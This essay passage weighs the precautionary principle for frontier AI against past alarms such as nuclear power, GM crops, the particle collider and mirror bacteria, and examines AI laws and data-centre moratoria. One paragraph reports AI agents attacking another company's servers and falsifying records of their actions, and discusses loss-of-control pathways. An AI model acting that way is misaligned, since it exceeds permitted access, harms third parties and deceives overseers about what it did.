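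A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, enough to prevent nearly 200 deaths a year if it replaces coal. Over twenty years it would prevent about 4,000 deaths, roughly the number a United Nations forum expected the Chernobyl disaster to cause eventually among the people most exposed. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Slower growth in demand and high interest rates explain many of the cancellations. But if opposition and the rules it produced stopped only 25 large reactors that would have replaced coal, they caused nearly 5,000 additional deaths a year. The economist Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

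Those figures rely on hindsight, so a fairer test uses what people knew in 1975. That year a study for the American nuclear regulator estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause about 3,300 early deaths. Critics thought the study was far too optimistic about the odds of an accident, and the regulator later withdrew its support for the study's summary. Even so, a meltdown would have been a regional disaster, and nobody had evidence that one could lead to global ruin. The case for banning reactors also fails on consistency, because burning coal had known dangers. Coal smoke had killed thousands of Londoners in a few days in 1952, and President Johnson's science advisers had warned him in 1965 that carbon dioxide could change the climate.

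The fear about weapons was better founded. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Every step from there to a nuclear war was plausible, and governments had evidence for most of them. But the least burdensome effective precaution was to inspect reactors and restrict the sale of equipment for extracting plutonium, which still lets countries build power plants. So the activists were right about one danger but wrong about the remedy, and nobody could have worked that out from their certainty alone.

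### Genetically modified crops

In 2014 Nassim Taleb and four co-authors tried to state a precautionary principle that would escape Sunstein's objection. They limited it to irreversible ruin that could spread worldwide. They exempted nuclear power because its accidents stay local. They condemned genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and spread their genes, and put the burden of proof on the crops' developers.

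That combines a demanding damage condition with a very weak knowledge condition. Turner and Hartzell mention worries of the time, such as whether modified maize was killing monarch butterflies. Those worries had mechanisms, but only for local or gradual damage. Taleb's group had a general argument about complex systems but no specific path from any crop in use to global ruin. Maize, for example, can barely scatter its own seeds without a farmer. The group regarded traditional breeding as safe because it proceeds by small steps, but breeders had also spent decades using radiation to make large changes to the genes of seeds.

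By then farmers were already growing modified crops on about 180 million hectares. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no evidence that these crops were riskier to eat than others, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although herbicide-resistant weeds were a serious problem for farmers. Taleb could rightly answer that twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence against a very rare one, but the same is true of mobile phones. Without a mechanism by which modified crops could cause a disaster, the possibility of one is no more a reason to ban them than to ban anything else.

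Precaution against genetically modified crops has harmed people. In 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines stopped field trials of a modified aubergine. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, calls the ruling a landmark, the first to make the precautionary principle a decisive ground for acting against such crops. The court reversed itself the next year, but in 2024 a lower court stopped farmers from growing either the aubergine or Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency also causes irreversible harm, blinding hundreds of thousands of children worldwide each year, many of whom die soon afterwards.

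### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN, near Geneva, switched on its new particle collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii, arguing that the American government, which had helped pay for the collider, should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. They lost, and an appeals court later said that the lack of a statement would not cause the Earth's destruction.

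The damage in this story could not be worse, so the case for precaution depends on whether the collider could plausibly cause it. Five physicists who reviewed the collider's safety for CERN pointed out that cosmic rays hit the Earth with at least as much energy, and have already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment at least a hundred thousand times. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, closed this gap in the argument with another physicist, Steven Giddings, by pointing to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole.

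The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, raised a subtler problem in "Probing the Improbable". When experts say that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, they mean that it is one in a billion if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose that one careful argument in a thousand contains a fatal mistake, and that the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 if this argument contains one. The last term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the figure the experts gave. Such mistakes do happen. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

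Ord and his colleagues praised the collider review's thoroughness but didn't think it settled the question. Their formula could revive the objection that the argument licenses precaution against any new technology, since anyone can say that the proof of a technology's safety might be wrong. Whether it does depends on P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. For the collider, that probability was small, because physicists would have had no good reason to expect a dangerous black hole even if the review's argument about cosmic rays had contained a mistake. The review was also more reliable because it used more than one argument. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

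The collider has been running at high energy since 2010. By the test, the concern about it was a false alarm before it was switched on, and the review was a sensible, inexpensive precaution.

### Germs that don't exist yet

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities so that scientists can study them. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. There is evidence for each step by which this research could lead to catastrophe: the altered virus spreads between mammals, flu pandemics have killed millions, and viruses have escaped from laboratories. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected several people and killed one.

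The two sides disagree about the odds. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, at least a hundred times the floor of one in a million. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, replied with an estimate far below the floor. He and his supporters also say that the work helps with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in the wild, so stopping it also carries risks. The American government paused funding for some experiments in 2014, allowed them again under review in 2017, and ordered another halt in 2025.

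Mirror life is a clearer case. Many biological molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants across the world. They thought building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that it would be safe.

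Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and gave up that work. Others in the field met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss which research should stop. They still disagree, particularly about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, but the biology behind each step is well established. The precaution also gives up very little, because scientists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, and hardly anybody needs a whole mirror bacterium. This is close to the situation Gardiner had in mind.

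A danger can also meet the mechanism condition early enough for governments to act, as CFCs did. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nearly every government has since agreed to phase the gases out.

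In this table, a justified alarm is one that the evidence of the day supported, whether or not a disaster followed:

| Alarm | Evidence of a path to global harm at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | None; the worst cases were regional | False alarm |
| Spread of nuclear weapons through civilian technology | Strong after 1974 | Justified, but not as a reason to stop building power plants |
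| Genetically modified crops | None beyond a general argument | False alarm |
| Large Hadron Collider | None, and good evidence against | False alarm |
| CFCs | None in 1930; strong from 1974 | Justified from 1974 |
| Gain-of-function research | Strong for each step, with a bitter dispute about the odds | Undecided |
| Mirror bacteria | Strong in theory; nobody has made one | Justified so far |

### Everyone thinks theirs is the exception

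The test sorts these cases sensibly, but a critic could say that whoever devised it already knew the answers. Aaronson's deeper point is that anyone who finds a new danger convincing should remember how convincing the old ones were. The opponents of nuclear power also thought they had specific evidence, and the nuclear executives who said their technology was different turned out to be more or less right. On this view, the best guide to a new technology is its reference class, the set of similar cases whose results we know, and most technologies have done far more good than harm.

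Alexander answered that specific evidence can override the record, as it would if Osama bin Laden opened a supervirus laboratory. That example is uncontroversial, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough. Suppose that, going by the record, one in a hundred alarms about global ruin is justified. If the evidence for a new alarm is ten times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, and the probability from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The record still matters, since the danger remains unlikely, but a 9 per cent chance of ruin is too high to ignore.

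If the evidence is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, the probability stays at 1 per cent. The sincerity of the people raising the alarm is evidence of this kind, because campaigners are sincere about real and imaginary dangers alike. Aaronson's history is therefore a good reason to ignore campaigners' certainty, but a much weaker reason to ignore evidence that a virus spreads between ferrets.

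The record of false alarms may also be weaker evidence against precaution than he suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel looked at well-known examples of excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Meanwhile, delays in acting on dangers such as asbestos had often done serious harm. Nuclear power is a large exception, which may be why people bring it up so often.

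There is also no neutral way to choose the reference class. Someone who groups AI with electricity rather than with nuclear weapons or invasive species will be optimistic. Aaronson doesn't rely on the record alone. He would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so he too would stop at some level of risk. An early commenter on his post replied that the risk from AI couldn't reasonably be put below 30 per cent, a disagreement about AI that the history of nuclear power can't settle.

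In 2023 Aaronson proposed that curiosity should outweigh fear until the concrete harm from chatbots reached, say, 0.001 per cent of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year, and 0.001 per cent of that is about 12 deaths. This is a sensible way to judge a product that does its damage gradually, but it doesn't work for a danger that may arrive all at once, such as mirror bacteria, which have so far killed nobody.

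### How frontier AI does on the test

The risk from AI is well above the floor of one in a million. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent is 3,800 times the floor, and they were the less worried group. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a billion is below the floor only if he is almost certain of his reasoning. If he allows a 1 per cent chance that his argument is wrong, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in that case, the total is one in 10,000. The collider's defenders could reply that danger would be unlikely even if they were wrong, but a sceptic about AI can't say that as confidently after the break-ins of 2026.

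Forecasts are only opinions, though, and AI does less well on the mechanism. The path through engineered pathogens is the better supported. Viruses copy themselves, a small number of skilled people can already make dangerous ones, and Anthropic treats its best models as able to help with known weapons. It is doubtful whether a model can replace the scarce experts needed for something worse. Anthropic judges that its models can't yet, although the time they save has been growing. On this path AI narrowly passes, and it resembles gain-of-function research in 2014, with evidence for most of the steps and a dispute about the odds.

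The evidence on loss of control has changed more. When Aaronson wrote, the worst behaviour he could point to was a chatbot declaring its love for a journalist, and he observed that "the alien hasn't drawn a weapon yet". In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers, and some falsified the record of what they had done. There is now evidence for the steps of escape, cooperation and deception, but none for the step that would make the harm permanent, in which AI systems keep control while people who know about it try to take it back.

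Neither mirror bacteria nor AI agents that people can't stop exist, but biologists can derive most of what mirror bacteria would do from established facts about molecules. Nobody has a theory of AI that allows a comparable derivation. Those who expect a permanent loss of control are extrapolating from agents that people could stop to agents that people can't stop. That is much stronger support than a story about aliens, and stronger than anything Taleb's group had against genetically modified maize. But it isn't evidence for every step, so this path passes the test only under a looser reading that accepts a reasonable extrapolation for the last step.

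So the objection that the argument proves too much doesn't defeat the exception. One can worry about frontier AI and still approve of genetically modified crops and particle colliders, because nobody had evidence of a path from them to global ruin. One can approve of nuclear reactors too, because inspections and export controls were a less burdensome way to address the spread of nuclear weapons than a ban on power plants. But under the looser reading, people who use extrapolation to fill the gap in the case against AI have to let their opponents extrapolate the dangers of a ban, including a war over enforcing it and a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Testing and disclosure are still easy to justify after that comparison, but a worldwide ban may not be.

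## Whether an exception can stay narrow in practice

Someone could accept every step of the case for an exception and still expect it to grow into the kind of system that delayed the SunZia line. Rules that make AI companies test their models and publish the results are easy to justify, but so was a law that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. In July 1974 Americans began taking new precautions with genetic research and with research on people. The precautions for genetic research shrank within a decade, while those for research on people spread far beyond the abuses that had prompted them.

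### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce this pause, but as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it.

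The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory security and prohibited six kinds of experiment.

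The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the start of 1979. By 1982 most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions, and American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

New evidence made this possible. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too feeble to cause an epidemic, whatever genes scientists gave it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then carried out a version of the experiment that people had feared. In a maximum-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

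The NIH could act on this evidence quickly because it had written the guidelines itself and could amend them after consulting an advisory committee. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977. If one had passed, relaxing the rules might have taken another act of Congress.

Precautionary restrictions lasted longer where outsiders could sue. In 1983 the NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria modified to protect potato plants from frost. Opponents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, arguing that the NIH hadn't properly assessed the environmental effects, and a judge stopped the test in 1984. Scientists first sprayed such bacteria on a field in 1987.

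Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for AI, but Rowe and Martin could test something close to the worst case in a sealed room. Nobody can do that with a permanent loss of control, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

### Ethics boards

Congress passed the National Research Act the same month Berg's letter appeared. Two years earlier, a reporter had revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease develop. The act required institutions that received federal health research money to have a board approve their research on people.

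These boards also came to review surveys, interviews and studies of ordinary medical care. The historian Zachary Schrag describes in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) how rules written with medical experiments in mind spread to the social sciences, although officials had little evidence that interviews were harming anyone.

In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues measured some of the time and work that local review boards require. They wanted to observe routine practice at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and needed local approval for each. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Most of the changes the boards requested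 were to the wording of consent forms.

Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a five-step checklist to prevent catheter infections, and it saved an estimated 1,500 lives in eighteen months. In late 2007 a federal office decided that using the checklist and recording the results was research that needed ethics approval and patients' consent. The office stopped the programme and backed down only after a public outcry.

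Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much abuse the boards prevent, so these losses don't prove that the system does more harm than good. The system spread partly because its rules apply to research on people whether or not the research is dangerous. Penalties also encouraged caution, since federal regulators suspended research around 2000 at several leading universities whose boards had been too lax, but no university suffered a similar penalty for being too slow. Revised federal rules now exclude oral history and require most studies run at more than one site to use a single board, but those changes took more than forty years.

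### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two bills on frontier AI became narrower over time. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

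Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly on the grounds that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill's sponsor complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Politicians can easily present a narrow threshold as a loophole, even though supporters of an exception see it as a strength.

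Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill by giving lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue and by counting some kinds of safety incident only if they caused harm.

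| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
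| Before training | Safety protocol and full shutdown capability | Nothing |
| Before release | Testing, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | A published report |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules, so private groups cannot use those rules to bring the kind of lawsuit that made the National Environmental Policy Act a source of vetoes.

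The narrowing weakened the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions to find out whether companies are complying.

SB 53 is wider than the exception in one respect. Its threshold of fifty injuries or $1 billion of damage describes a serious accident, but not a global or necessarily irreversible one. More than twenty weather disasters each did at least $1 billion of damage in the United States in 2024. A low threshold does little harm in a disclosure law, but if a later legislature attached a licence requirement to the same definition, the state could block a model over dangers that society accepts from many other products.

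The effect of the 10²⁶-operation threshold will also change over time. Suppose the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $3 million in ten years, so far more developers would cross the threshold without any change in the law. Better training methods would meanwhile let companies build dangerous models below it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators anticipated this second problem and found that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

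### Changes since October 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by the beginning of December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

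Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. The proposed requirements on companies have therefore grown since October, but the federal threshold hasn't changed. The proposals may not become law soon, since the Democrats will have about 60 per cent of the House and 56 seats in the Senate, less than the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

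A similar bill in Utah had the same computing threshold and heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It died in the state senate earlier in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

AI law as a whole is much broader than this. A technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But the breadth comes mostly from concerns such as deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, and some of it has been scaled back. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a lighter law based on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. So far, there is little sign that rules about catastrophic risk cause the other rules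 to multiply.

### Data centres

Data centre construction is a harder test of whether an exception can stay narrow. Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new data centres by the end of September 2026, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. In July New York became the first state to do so, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted environmental permits for projects that need more than 50 megawatts for up to a year (WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026)).

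Texas followed in August. Companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts to the state's main grid, several times its record demand. Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of the data centres in the queue, and the grid operator delayed its review of their requests (Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026)). In September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres, with no fixed end date (Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026)).

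Officials justified these pauses by citing electricity bills, water, noise and grid reliability. But frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so someone who wants to slow it down because they think extinction is a serious possibility might welcome any obstacle to data centres, even one based on concerns about water. Without a federal law, a county zoning board may have the only veto anybody can use. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, explains how to stop, slow and restrict data centres, partly through tougher permitting.

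One problem with this answer is that the pauses have delayed very little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the restrictions with thousands of planned projects. It expected delays to only three, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. American companies should open about 38 gigawatts in 2027, so the delay amounts to roughly three weeks' worth of that year's construction. Most pauses don't affect projects that already have approval, and some cover places where nobody plans to build. (The estimate leaves out the Texas halt on environmental permits.)

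A larger delay would still be poorly targeted. A megawatt limit applies equally to a company training a dangerous model and one storing photographs. New York will lift its pause once the state has finished its standards for data centres, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. A developer could meet all of those standards with quieter fans and better cooling, without making its model any less dangerous. The delay would have option value only if safety researchers happened to use the time well.

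A supporter of the exception should judge data centres as they would judge a factory. The harms are mostly local and well understood, and developers can pay for grid upgrades, recycle water and muffle noise. Someone who supports a zoning veto on data centres for the sake of AI safety, but condemns the same veto on flats, gives people who think progress can only be sped up or slowed down as a whole good reason to doubt that any exception will stay narrow. The public already connects data centres with the effects of AI. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports a November exit poll in which voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

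The New Republic argues that data centres are an embarrassment for the abundance movement. Communities now resist them mainly through public meetings, air quality standards and public interest lawsuits, which abundance writers often blame for blocking construction. The magazine says the movement has not addressed this. It also argues that the data centre boom undercuts the movement's central premise, because the country can evidently build when large corporations want it to.

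The second point is weak. The boom shows that some of the world's richest companies can get through the process, not that a builder of small blocks of flats can, and the magazine itself grants that the restrictions differ. The first point deserves an answer. Abundance supporters could say that communities should have strict, predictable rules about pollution and bills, and that officials should enforce them, as they failed to do with xAI in Memphis. They could also oppose the non-disclosure agreements that local officials there signed, which left even some city councillors uninformed. None of this requires a veto, but supporters of building first who say nothing about the pollution make the charge look fair.

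### What seems to keep an exception narrow

A stated threshold helps keep an exception narrow, provided it measures the danger. The NIH guidelines sorted experiments by estimated risk, so officials could move a type of experiment to a lower category when the evidence changed. The ethics boards' rules covered research on people in general, so they applied even to a hospital checklist. But any numerical threshold is open to bargaining. Hochul set the threshold for data centres at 50 megawatts, while a bill New York's legislature had already passed set it at 20. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reports that supporters were still urging her to sign stricter rules in December. For AI, a test of what a model can do would be a better threshold than computing power, but Anthropic's dispute with Zvi Mowshowitz over biological weapons shows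 how hard it is to write a test that outsiders can check.

A restriction is easier to remove when one accountable person or body controls it. The NIH could relax its own guidelines, whereas Green's team had to satisfy board after board. In Texas, Abbott's office told regulators in November that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and they resumed work on permits. But the findings weren't yet public, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the decision. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a new pause (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). One official can therefore revive a restriction as easily as end it. Nuclear regulation also had a single agency with a clearly defined subject, yet that agency presided over rules that made reactors much more expensive.

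The evidence is better for deadlines that have consequences when missed. Agencies missed Congress's two-year limit for most of the environmental impact statements they finished in 2024, but deadlines worked better for drug approval. From 1992 manufacturers paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which in return had to meet review targets, and approval times roughly halved over the following years. The faster reviews may have made approvals less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though the agency disputed their data. An AI regulator facing a deadline would also need enough staff to do the tests in time.

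Expiry dates force people to decide again, but they don't determine the outcome. In Indiana, at least 50 counties had restricted data centres by October, up from about 30 in July. DeKalb County's six-month pause expired, while several others became permanent bans or new zoning rules (Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026)). In Moreno Valley, California, the councillor who proposed a 45-day pause said she wanted to make sure the city never had a data centre (KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026)). Two counties in North Dakota, however, lifted their pauses early. The recombinant DNA pause ended on time because the scientists who called for it wanted to resume their work and had already asked for a meeting to decide how.

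How long a rule should last depends on how fast the technology changes. Fiefia used this argument against a proposed three-year override of state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel that Keith covered. The same is true of a licence requirement, because a threshold that catches only the most dangerous models in 2027 may catch ordinary ones by 2030.

This evidence has a gap, because neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill, as its sponsors have described it, gives an agency the power to stop a model. Disclosure laws have stayed fairly narrow, but a licensing office would have to decide on each model, and its officials would be blamed if they approved one that did great damage. The ethics boards had the same incentive to avoid blame. Anyone who proposes a licence for frontier AI therefore needs to explain why the licensing officials would behave more like the NIH in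 1979 than like the boards that held up Green's study.
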